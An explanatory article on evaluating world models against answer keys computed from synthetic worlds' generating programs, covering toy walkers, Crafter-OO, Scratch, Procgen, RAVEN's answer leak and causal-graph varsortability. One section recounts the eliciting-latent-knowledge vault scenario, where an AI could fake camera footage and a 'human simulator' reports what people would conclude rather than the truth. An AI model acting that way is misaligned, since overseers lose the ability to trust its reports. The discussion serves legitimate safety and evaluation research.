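# Synthetic worlds with known programs as ground truth for evaluating world models

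## World models, generating programs and the limit of human answer keys

A world model is a learned model of how an environment works. It predicts what will happen next given the current situation and an action, so a robot or a game-playing program can use it to compare actions before taking any of them. Researchers evaluate a world model by asking it questions and checking its answers against an answer key. For a kitchen or a city street, people have to supply the key from what they know or have measured. Some environments, such as a board game, a grid of moving blocks or a simulated solar system, run entirely from code. The experimenter has the complete rules for these environments and can compute the key, including answers that no person has worked out. Such an environment is called a synthetic world, and the code that produces everything that happens in it is its generating program.

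The idea of a world model is older than deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to theories of mental models in cognitive science and to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with neural networks and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own learned model. The term is now used much more broadly. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a narrow reading (a model that predicts what would follow if an agent took certain actions) from a broad one (any model that predicts or generates future states of the world). It points out that a model can be good at generating video and still be a poor basis for controlling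 a robot. Experiments on synthetic worlds mostly use the term in a sense that covers both readings, to mean a learned model of how an environment's state changes. This model may be a separate component or may be implicit in a network trained only for prediction.

A world model should be useful for many different tasks. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who cooks regularly in their own kitchen. They can use the same model of the kitchen to estimate from the steam when a covered pot will be done, notice that the knives have moved to another drawer, and plan the steps of several recipes at once.

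### The terms, in a world of five positions

A very small world can illustrate the basic terms. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of positions numbered 1 to 5. At each step it moves left (L), moves right (R) or stays. It cannot step off either end, so L is illegal at 1 and R is illegal at 5, and illegal moves never occur. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used versions of this world with two to five positions.

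The state of a world is everything the generating program needs in order to compute what comes next. For the walker that is a single number, its position. The transition function is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. Writing s for the position:

- after R, the next position is s + 1 (legal when s is 1, 2, 3 or 4);
- after L, the next position is s − 1 (legal when s is 2, 3, 4 or 5);
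- after stay, the next position is s (always legal).

The program also has to choose the moves. In the version that Vafa and colleagues used, it picks uniformly at random from the legal moves at the current position. Only the choice of move is random, because the position and the move together determine the next position. In other worlds, transitions are random too, so the transition function gives a probability for each possible next state.

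Here is one run of seven moves.

| Move number | Position before | Legal moves | Move drawn | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stay, R | R | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | L, stay, R | R | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | L, stay, R | stay | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | L, stay, R | L | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | L, stay, R | R | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | L, stay, R | R | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | L, stay, R | R | 5 |

The first move had two legal options and each of the other six had three, so the probability of exactly this run is 1/2 × (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 1,458.

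An observation is the part of the state, or the signal from it, that the learner receives. The networks in this experiment received only the moves (R, R, stay, L, R, R, R). The position is hidden, but it can be worked out by adding the number of R's to the starting position, 1, and subtracting the number of L's, which for this run gives 1 + 5 − 1 = 5. A learner that joined halfway through, without knowing the starting position, would often be left with several possible positions.

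Warrier and colleagues write the same ingredients in the standard notation for partly hidden worlds, as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O, a transition function T and an observation function Ω, which gives the probability of each observation. This notation lets them define an environment-level query exactly, as a computable function that takes the whole environment as its input and returns an answer. "Where is the walker after this run?" concerns one run, whereas "Can the walker get from 5 to 1 in three moves?" concerns the rules themselves. The answer to the second question is no, because the walker needs four moves, but a learner could watch many runs without encountering the question. An experimenter who has the generating program can apply the query to the environment directly and use the output as the answer key.

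### What a human answer key leaves out

An answer key written by people covers only questions that somebody can already answer. A test based on it can show that a model has caught up with its examiners, but not that the model is right about things they don't know. Where the key is wrong, a model loses marks for answering correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this limit in its own field, which tries to read what a language model knows from its internal activity. The paper says that experiments on questions human experts can't answer are impractical because there would be no ground truth against which to measure progress. It describes a workaround known as "sandwiching", in which people who know less than the experts supervise the model and the experts grade the results. This is a reasonable way to rehearse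 for the harder problem, but the key is still limited to what the experts know.

Researchers can check many predictions against recorded outcomes without an expert. They can compare today's forecast with tomorrow's weather, for example, even if no person could have made that forecast. Much of the testing of world models relies on such records. But the records omit the parts of the state that no sensor reached, and they cannot establish what a different action would have led to. Warrier and colleagues similarly object that existing evaluations test only properties measurable from observed interactions.

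In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a model could come to know more than its examiners. One is through better instruments. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but no one observed it and corrected the calculated position until Johann Galle pointed a suitable telescope at the sky in 1846. The other is through better inference from the same data. A drone and its human operator may receive the same laser-ranging measurements. The operator sees only an unreadable cloud of points, but the drone's software uses them to work out the shape and distance of nearby objects.

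*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the best-known statement of the resulting worry. It imagines an AI system that operates a vault with a diamond inside. One component predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions, and the system picks sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences would lose the diamond but leave the camera showing it safely on its pedestal. A component that predicts the faked footage correctly must in some form have computed that tampering takes place, so one would like to train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?". People can supply training answers only for the cases they understand, and two mechanisms fit all of those answers. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond,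 while a "human simulator" outputs whatever a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ on the cases that nobody can mark. Friedl and colleagues later proved a version of this result. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a training method that does not favour any one of several equally capable agents may produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere.

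The same ambiguity arises in the five-position world if an examiner can follow the walker for only ten moves, then loses count and keeps repeating the last position he was sure of. One network might compute the position while another reproduces the examiner's answers. Both get the same marks on runs of ten moves or fewer. On a run of 100 moves their answers usually differ, and when they do, the examiner's key marks the wrong answer as correct. The generating program gives the correct position after move 100 as well as after move 10, so an experimenter who marks with the program can tell the networks apart.

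ARC locates the core difficulty of the vault problem in learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A synthetic world removes one obstacle because the experimenter wrote the variables that the questions refer to. The meaning of "position" and its true value are both known, so the remaining uncertainty is all about the network. This does not solve the vault problem, because nobody has a program for the vault. Whether results from synthetic worlds carry over to models of the real world is a separate and harder question.

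### Three ways for an answer to be missing

"Nobody knows the answer" covers three quite different situations, and a computed answer key helps with them to different degrees.

Sometimes a question has no human answer only because nobody has worked it out. For example, there are 707 different legal runs of seven moves in the five-position world. Anyone can calculate this by hand by keeping a tally for each position of how many runs end there. For each further move, the new tally at a position is its own old tally plus those of its immediate neighbours. Questions like this are easy to produce in bulk, and they are useful because a model is unlikely to have found the answers in its training data.

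A computer that has the rules can answer other questions that no unaided person could. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a variant of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. The rules fit in two sentences, but for one pair of part-filled boards, about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both. No one could list them all, but their number can be calculated from the rules. Similarly, the walker has about 2.8 × 10⁴³ legal runs of 100 moves, the length that Vafa and colleagues used for it in 2025. These are too many to generate one by one, but continuing the five tallies from the pencil calculation for 100 rounds gives the exact total almost instantly. Whether a question can be answered therefore depends on the method of calculation as well as the size of the world.

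Sometimes the program is known, but computing the answer from it is infeasible. The rules of chess fit in a short program and determine, in principle, whether any position is a win, a draw or a loss under best play, but nobody can complete the calculation outside endings with only a few pieces left. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) test whether a superhuman engine's answers agree with one another, because people can see who won a game but cannot determine the ground truth for individual moves. For instance, if a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it cannot change its value. They gave Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays well above human level, 200,000 randomly generated positions of this type and compared its evaluations across such rotations and reflections. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win),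 the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases.

Each large disagreement proves that at least one of the evaluations is wrong, but not which one. An engine could also pass every such check while being consistently wrong. Consistency checks are therefore much weaker than an answer key. An experimenter who wants an answer key has to choose a world, and questions about it, for which the calculation finishes.

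### Chess and Othello transcripts

The approach grew out of experiments on board games. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained language models on chess games written as bare lists of moves, using next-token prediction, which means predicting each symbol in a sequence from those before it. Their notation gives the starting square and then the destination, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. Given the moves so far followed by "f1", the network predicts a destination for that piece, and a program with the rules of chess can check whether the move is legal. In their worked example, the piece is a bishop with five legal destinations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did the same with Othello, a simpler game in which players flip each other's discs. They generated 20 million training games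 of random legal moves and gave the network only the squares played. A short program can compute the colour of every disc after any list of moves, so they could check answers about the hidden board as well as the legality of the next move. Networks in both games learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, though how much that reveals about their world models is in dispute. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues credit these two experiments with pioneering games as a testbed, and extend the idea to any world with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, including the street map of Manhattan. Chess is still used in *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games that tests whether networks can track the exact board from the moves.

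## Building a synthetic world and the data drawn from it

An experimenter who wants a computed answer key must first write the rules, sample worlds that follow them, choose what the learner observes and how to generate the training runs, and hold out some worlds for the test. Each of these choices affects what a high score means, and a careless one can let a model score well without learning the rules.

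### Writing the rules

The most direct approach is to write a small world from scratch. Warrier and colleagues wrote 43 of them in Autumn, a programming language that Das and colleagues introduced in 2023 for describing cause and effect on two-dimensional grids. An Autumn program sets the size of the grid, defines types of object (a shape, colours and some internal fields), places the objects, and specifies how each one behaves when the player does nothing. The rest of the transition function consists of event rules, each of which pairs a condition with a change, such as "when the player clicks on this treasure, mark it as revealed".

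The worked example is a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. The program puts three treasures in random places, and the player moves a grey probe with the arrow keys. A blue bar along the top row gives a noisy reading of how near the closest treasure is. The world takes about two dozen lines of code. Programs this short are easy to check by eye and to alter one rule at a time, but they leave out most of what makes larger games difficult.

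Larger games already exist, but their state is harder to access. In Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. The original engine spreads its state across many linked objects in memory, including timers and a random-number generator that the player never sees. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the game as Crafter-OO, which keeps its entire state in a single structured record: the terrain, the creatures, the player's inventory, each zombie's attack cooldown and the state of the random-number generator.

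The transition function in Crafter-OO takes this record and one of 17 actions and returns the next record. It first reconstructs the live game from the record, starting with the player because the zombies need a reference to the player. It then advances the original engine by one step and exports the result as a new record. This is a pure function, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The experimenter can also edit the record before running the function, rather than wait for a situation to come up in play. To test coal mining, for example, Khan and colleagues put coal at cell (6, 5), stand the player at (5, 5) facing it, and add a wooden pickaxe to the inventory.

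Researchers chose the rules in both of these designs, whereas *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) draws partly on programs that ordinary users wrote in Scratch, a visual environment for building games and animations out of blocks. These projects are more varied than anything one laboratory would invent, but the project file does not contain all of the rules. In one example, pressing the right arrow moves a basket 40 steps, but a basket at x = 208 stops at 240 because the Scratch virtual machine (the software that executes projects) keeps objects on the stage. An answer key based on the project's blocks alone would wrongly give 248, so the generating program has to include the virtual machine.

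In a physics simulator, the numerical method is part of the rules in the same way. The simulator advances time in small steps, and the step length changes the result. Suppose it drops a ball from rest, and at each step adds 9.81 × the step length to the speed, then adds speed × the step length to the distance fallen. With steps of 0.1 seconds the ball falls 5.40 metres in the first second, and with steps of 0.01 seconds it falls 4.95 metres. The exact formula gives 4.905 metres. The simulator's answer is therefore exact for the simulated world at that step length, but only approximate for a real ball in a vacuum. An experimenter who scores a model against that answer should say whether the question is about the simulated ball or the real one.

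### Getting the same run twice

The answer key is useful only if the program gives the same results when rerun. A program that involves chance can do this, because computers usually produce "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. But the outcome also depends on the order in which the program uses the numbers. Suppose the next two numbers are 0.2 and 0.7, and a zombie moves when its number is below 0.5. If the program processes zombie A before zombie B, only A moves, and if the order is reversed, only B does. A new version of the software that changed this order would change the rest of the run even with the same seed and the same rules for zombie behaviour, so replay needs a fixed software version as well as a fixed seed.

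Lin pins the virtual machine to a single release (scratch-vm 5.0.300), fixes the seed and injects key presses and clicks on a fixed schedule. The clock, which Scratch projects can read, and the identifiers that the virtual machine assigns while a project runs also need to be controlled. A filter removes any project that fails to execute, needs unsupported extensions, lacks image or sound files, ends immediately or behaves differently when replayed. A second, independent replay must then reproduce each test item's answer exactly.

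Rounding is a further problem for physics simulators. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and a series of collisions can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Experimenters can force a fixed order, which often slows the simulation, or limit the questions to periods short enough that the differences stay small. Scoring also needs a tolerance. Lin accepts a Scratch object's position if it is within 0.001 of the correct value, and most other numbers if they are within a millionth.

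Because the Crafter-OO record includes the random-number generator, it fully determines the next state. An experimenter can therefore replay a world exactly, or rerun it with one thing changed to see what would have happened. A model could in theory predict every random outcome by imitating the generator and the order of updates, but it would then have learned the quirks of one piece of software. Khan and colleagues want their models to learn rules such as "zombies move at random but chase the player when close", so they ask for probabilities rather than exact outcomes.

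### Sampling worlds, observations and training runs

A learner can memorise a single world, so experimenters usually write a family of worlds with adjustable parameters and sample from it. The walker's line is a family with one parameter, the number of positions. Lin supplements the users' projects with ten families of generated projects, each built around a mechanism such as collisions, delayed effects or hidden variables. Layouts, thresholds and starting states vary within each family. In one family the scheduled action changes nothing, which reveals models that always predict a change.

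The next choice is what the learner observes. The same world can be easy or impossible to learn depending on how much of its state the learner sees, as this comparison shows.

| World | What the state includes | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Five-position line | The walker's position | The moves only |
| Treasure hunt in Autumn | Positions of the probe and treasures, and which treasures are revealed | The colour of each cell |
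| Crafter | A map of 64 × 64 cells, creatures, inventory, timers, random-number generator | A view of 7 × 9 cells |
| Crafter-OO | The same information in one record | The structured record |
| Scratch projects | Positions and costumes, plus variables, cloned objects and pending messages | In the main tests, a table of the current state with the program hidden |

*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022) reports the size of Crafter's view. In the Autumn worlds, an object can also lie under another, and a few worlds contain hidden processes, such as an invisible timer.

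The experimenter also needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to produce the training runs. The walker's program draws uniformly from the legal moves. In the long run, this policy puts the walker at position 5 for 2/13 of the time, or about one move in every six or seven. Suppose instead that the program draws L eight times as often as either of the other moves whenever L is legal. The walker then occupies position 5 only about once in 1,560 moves. The world, the questions and the answer key are the same, but a learner trained on these runs has almost no data about the right-hand end. If it fails on questions about position 5, the policy may be the cause. The choice of policy also mattered in Vafa and colleagues' (2024) experiment on Manhattan, where networks trained on random walks recovered the street map better than networks trained on shortest routes.

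Warrier and colleagues let the agents they test choose their own actions while exploring, instead of fixing the policy in advance, so the data each agent learns from depend partly on how well it explores. This is closer to how a person learns a new game, but it makes failures harder to diagnose, because an agent may have explored badly or drawn the wrong conclusions from good exploration.

### Holding out instances and holding out rules

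The simplest way to make a test set is to train on some worlds from a family and hold out others that follow the same rules. The held-out worlds must be separate from the training worlds in every respect that matters. Lin puts each Scratch project entirely in either the development set or the test set, because two items from the same project share all their rules.

A somewhat harder test changes the appearance of a world but keeps its rules the same. In its most extreme test, *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* trains agents in Crafter worlds with only one visual variant of an object, then tests them in worlds with only three other variants. An agent that relies on the original object's appearance will fail, even though the objects behave as before.

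Holding out rules makes the test even harder. Suppose a learner trains on lines of two, three and four positions, and the test uses a line of five. The rule that R adds one and is illegal at the right-hand end still works. But if the test world is a ring, where R leads from 5 back to 1, the old rule gives the wrong answer at 5, however well the learner knows it. Success with new instances shows that the learner has found a rule that extends to them, but to succeed with new rules it must notice that its old rule has failed and find another.

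The learner must have some way to discover the new rule, such as a description, a set of observed runs or a chance to act. A line and a ring produce identical observations until the walker goes off one of the ends, so a learner that has seen only moves in the middle cannot tell which one it is in, and a low score would not measure its ability. Tests with new rules therefore usually include a period of exploration. Warrier and colleagues let an agent explore each unfamiliar world without a time limit and reset it at any point before the test begins. They also keep some of their problems private so that the answers do not enter the training data of later models.

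### How many levels agents needed in CoinRun and Procgen

Experiments in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, showed how much training variety even the easier test can require. Until the late 2010s, researchers commonly tested agents on the same game levels they had trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well agents play levels they haven't trained on. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. The program generates each level entirely from a seed and can supply about 4.3 billion levels.

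Eight agents trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth trained on a new random level every time. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, then played test levels drawn from the same generator without any further training. The gap between an agent's success on training levels and on test levels measured how much it had memorised the training levels. With a small three-layer network, the gap was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best, and repeated levels can't explain its success. It trained on about two million levels, so the chance that a test level was a repeat was only roughly one in 2,000.

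The number of levels needed depended on the network and training method as well as the game. A deeper network did better on test levels at every training set size. When Cobbe and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 500 levels, standard methods for reducing memorisation narrowed the gap between training and test performance, and adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of them.

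*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels. In supervised learning, training performance often falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to a natural curriculum, in which easy levels teach skills that help with harder ones.

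In a further test, the experimenters trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each attempt began at level one, and an agent moved to the next level only when it succeeded. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making good progress. But when the experimenters shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general, even though the rules were the same as in training.

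*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still found the gap to be significant in all 16 games for algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization, which the original experiments used. But the level counts are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe fairly small image-processing networks that began with no knowledge and learned from rewards alone. We can't infer from them how many levels a current language model would need, since it has already read about a great many games. The counts are also based on success at a task, and Warrier and colleagues object that an agent can succeed with a memorised policy and no general understanding of the environment. Despite these limits, generating separate training and test levels from seeds is still a sensible minimum.

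### Answer options that give the answer away

Fresh test items offer no protection if the generator leaves traces of the answer in the question. The best-known case involves puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with one missing. Rules govern how attributes such as shape, size and colour change along the rows, and the test-taker picks the missing picture from eight options. *RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) generated 70,000 such puzzles by program. Because the program chose the rules, it could draw the right answer with certainty. It made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right one.

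A simplified puzzle with three attributes shows why that was a mistake. Suppose the right answer is a large grey triangle. Three of the seven wrong options differ from it only in shape, two only in size and two only in colour. Then five of the eight options are triangles, six are large and six are grey. Anyone who picks the most common value of each attribute gets the right answer without looking at the puzzle.

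Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained networks on only the answer options, without the puzzle's eight pictures. Guessing would score 12.5%. A general-purpose image network scored about 72%. CoPINet, a network designed for these puzzles, scored about 94%, higher than the roughly 91% it had scored when given the whole puzzle.

They then repaired the dataset by generating the options differently. The new program starts with the right answer and makes a copy with one attribute changed. It copies both pictures with a second attribute changed, then copies all four with a third changed, giving eight options. Each changed attribute has its correct value in exactly four of them, so the most common value is no longer a clue. On the repaired dataset, I-RAVEN, both networks fell to roughly chance when given only the options (about 12%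 and 14%). Given the whole puzzle, CoPINet fell to about 46%. This is well above chance, so it could make some use of the puzzles, but much of its original score probably came from the shortcut.

Every answer in RAVEN's key was correct, but the wrong options were flawed. A human test-writer might have made the same mistake, but would not have repeated it in the same way 70,000 times. Other generated tests could have the same weakness. For their prediction task, Warrier and colleagues ensure that exactly one of six options matches the true outcome, even in worlds with chance, but a model might still be able to identify it by comparing the options. Khan and colleagues generate false next states for Crafter-OO programmatically. One type gives the player the wrong tool after a crafting action, and a model must know the recipe to reject it. Another moves creatures to random distant places, which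 a model could reject just because creatures rarely travel so far in one step. The check that exposed RAVEN's flaw is easy to run on any multiple-choice test. It trains a model on the options without the question and measures whether the model still beats chance.

### Variance as a clue in simulated causal graphs

A leak can also be in the data themselves. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and causal discovery algorithms try to recover the arrows from measurements. Real measurements rarely come with a known graph, so researchers usually test the algorithms on simulated ones. The program draws a random graph, gives each arrow a strength, and computes each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that data made in this way often give away the causal order. (A DAG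 is a directed acyclic graph, meaning one whose arrows never lead back to where they started.)

Take three variables in a chain, where A causes B and B causes C:

- A = noise
- B = 1.5 × A + noise
- C = −1 × B + noise

Each noise term is independent and has a variance of 1, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. Multiplying a variable by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, and the variances of independent terms add up. So:

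- the variance of A is 1;
- the variance of B is 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25;
- the variance of C is (−1)² × 3.25 + 1 = 4.25.

Each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds some of its own. Sorting by variance gives A, B, C, which is the causal order. Ordinary regression then finds the arrows: predicting B from A gives a weight of 1.5, and predicting C from A and B gives a weight of 0 for A and −1 for B, so the only arrow into C comes from B. With enough data, this procedure recovers the whole graph without testing what causes what.

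Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the fraction of directed paths that start at a variable with lower variance than the one they end at, counting ties as one half. In the example, variance increases along all three paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C by way of B), so varsortability is 1. A value of 0.5 would mean that variance gives no information about the order. If the two strengths were 2 and 0.5 instead, the variances would be 1, 5 and 2.25, so one path in three would run from higher to lower variance and sorting would put C before B. But the usual ways of sampling graphs and strengths gave varsortability close to 1.

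On such data, sorting followed by regression performed about as well as the leading algorithms of the time, including NOTEARS, which searches for a graph by continuous optimisation. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, their simple method and NOTEARS both performed much worse, even though rescaling does not change any arrows in the graph. In real data, the scale often depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If someone recorded B in units 100 times larger, its variance would fall from 3.25 to 0.000325, and sorting would put it first.

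One reply is that variance can be legitimate evidence. Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that when the relations are linear and all the noise terms are Gaussian with the same variance, the data determine the graph. The example meets these conditions, but rescaling breaks them by giving the noise in A, B and C variances of 1, 0.31 and 0.24. An algorithm that assumes equal noise may do badly on rescaled data because that assumption is false. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) raised this kind of objection in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*. They gave counterexamples to the claim that high varsortability makes such algorithms succeed, and argued that the search getting stuck in poor solutions may be a larger problem. Their objection is a fair challenge to the explanation of why NOTEARS failed, but a much weaker defense of the benchmarks, since a method that only sorts and regresses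 still did well on them.

Rescaling the data after the simulation is also an incomplete fix. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise Models* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) sorts variables by R², which measures how well all the other variables predict each one. R² doesn't depend on units, and in many simulated graphs it tends to increase along the causal order, though not perfectly. In the chain above, R² is 0.69 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.76 for C, so sorting puts A first but swaps B and C. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the generator to rescale each variable before using it to compute its effects, so that variation can't build up along the chain. This removes the variance clue completely and, in their experiments with common types of graph, most of the R² clue. Anyone who builds a simulated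 benchmark can likewise try the crudest available shortcut first, and change the generator if the shortcut works.

### Worlds written by language models

Writing worlds by hand is slow, and researchers increasingly have language models write them. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish symbolic synthesis, which expresses the environment in code or other explicit rules, from neural synthesis, which uses a neural network as the environment. Only symbolic synthesis gives the experimenter rules from which to compute an answer key. A neural environment can be rerun, but its output can be checked only against more of its own output. They find that methods for checking correctness are well established, but there is much less research on whether generated environments are diverse, complex or realistic enough.

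Without such checks, errors are frequent. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 simulated websites that language models had generated for training web-browsing agents, with 6,842 tasks between them. It found an average of 12.4 defects per site, of four kinds: structural (a broken link), semantic (placeholder text or an invalid value), consistency (a product with different details on two pages) and feasibility (a task that needs a missing button). Feasibility defects were less frequent than other kinds but the most likely to make a task impossible, which means an agent in training is penalized for failing a task it could not have completed.

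Their remedy first converts each site into an explicit structure of pages, links, database records, permitted changes to the records, and tasks. Ordinary code then checks whether every page is reachable, whether the links work and whether the pages agree with the database. Additional verifiers check for problems of meaning, consistency and feasibility, and attach a confidence level to each problem they report. The system repairs defects in an order based on their priority and dependencies, then checks again. It stops when no critical defect remains and every task has a sequence of actions that completes it. By their own measure, the share of feasible tasks rose from 48.6% to 94.8%.

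That is a large improvement, although about one task in twenty was still infeasible. The simulator also doesn't run entirely on fixed rules. Deterministic code handles navigation and scrolling, but when the agent places an order or updates a profile, a generative component proposes the change to the database, and the system accepts it if it satisfies the site's constraints. More than one change might satisfy them. This may be adequate for training an agent, but an experimenter who wanted to compute an answer key from such a site would have to replace that component with fixed code, or save its outputs so that every replay uses the same ones.

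A flaw that makes a synthetic world worse for training can leave the answer key correct. If a generated shop has no checkout button, the program still determines what happens after every click, and the true answer to "Can a customer buy the lamp?" is no. Because the program defines the world, its results are correct by definition, but a question about that world can still rest on a false assumption or describe the rules loosely. For example, someone might write "How many clicks does it take to buy the lamp?" and take the answer from the design they had in mind, which included a checkout button.

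Worlds that were not written by language models carry the same risk. In the Autumn treasure hunt, Warrier and colleagues describe the blue bar as a noisy estimate of the probe's distance to the nearest treasure. The code computes the bar with a function named "sqdist", for squared distance, and adds a random error of −1, 0 or +1. So when the nearest treasure is two cells away in a straight line, the reading is 4 before the error is added. A question-writer working from the description would expect 2 and mark a model wrong for learning the actual rule. Running the program on a few hand-made cases before writing the question would expose the mismatch.

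## Computing answers that no human has worked out

Warrier and colleagues define an environment-level query as a computable function from an environment to an answer, so one query can apply to many worlds. For example, the answer to "What is the smallest number of moves from position 5 to position 1?" is 4 for the five-position line and 1 for the ring in which R leads from 5 back to 1. "Computable" means some procedure always finishes with the right answer, which excludes more questions than one might expect.

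No single distribution of runs determines properties such as whether one state is reachable from another or what an intervention would do. The generating program does determine them, but the experimenter still needs a way to calculate them that suits the world.

### Exact calculation

In a small world, the experimenter can often find the answer by solving a few equations. For example, the unknowns could be p₁ to p₅, the shares of time that the walker spends at each of the five positions in the long run if it picks uniformly from its legal moves.

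The walker cannot cross from 1 to 2 twice without crossing back in between, so over a long run it crosses in each direction equally often. At position 1 it has two legal moves and picks R half the time, so p₁/2 of all its moves are crossings from 1 to 2. At position 2 it has three legal moves and picks L a third of the time, so p₂/3 of all its moves are crossings from 2 to 1. These are equal, so p₁ is two thirds of p₂. By the same reasoning, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are equal, and p₅ is two thirds of p₄. The five shares are therefore in the ratio 2 : 3 : 3 : 3 : 2, which adds up to 13, so the walker spends 2/13 of its time at each end and 3/13 at each inner position.

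Finding how long the walker takes on average to reach a position requires different equations. Let h₁ be the average number of moves from position 1 to position 5, h₂ the average from position 2 to position 5, and so on. From position 1, the walker makes one move and is then equally likely to be at 1 or 2, so h₁ = 1 + h₁/2 + h₂/2. The inner positions give similar equations, such as h₂ = 1 + (h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/3, and h₅ is 0. The solution is h₁ = 26, h₂ = 24, h₃ = 19 and h₄ = 11. The shortest route from 1 to 5 takes four moves, but the random walker takes 26 on average.

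This method needs one equation for each state. A computer can solve millions of such equations if each state leads to only a few others, but a survival game like Crafter has far too many states.

### Exhaustive backward search

Games with two opposing players need a different method, because the value of a position depends on best play by both sides. In one simple game, players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces an empty pile has already lost. A pile of one or two stones is a win for the player to move, who can take them all. Three stones are a loss, because either move leaves the opponent with a winning pile. Four and five are wins, because the player can leave three. Repeating this reasoning for larger piles shows, without playing any games, that every multiple of three is a loss for the player to move.

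Endgame tablebases do the same for chess. A tablebase lists every possible position with certain pieces on the board, along with its result under perfect play. The program that builds it starts by marking the positions in which one side is already checkmated. It then marks the positions from which a player can move to one of these, then those in which every move by the defender leads to a marked win for the opponent, and so on. When no more positions can be marked, the rest are draws.

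Captures and promotions constrain the order in which a program can solve chess endings. *Op1*, a post on the free chess website Lichess, explains that a capture in an eight-piece ending leads to a seven-piece ending, so the seven-piece tables have to exist first. Pawns can promote, so the program must solve endings without pawns before endings with one pawn, and those before endings with two. Players occasionally have to promote to a lesser piece than a queen, so considering only queens would put some wrong answers into the table, although for one ending with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, it would reduce the number of eight-piece endings required from 175 to 8.

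The seven-piece tables cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, generating one set took five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ eight-piece positions, nearly 100 times as many, and according to the Op1 post, a complete set is not expected soon. The post announces a partial set, limited to positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn obstruct each other on the same file. These make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in practical games.

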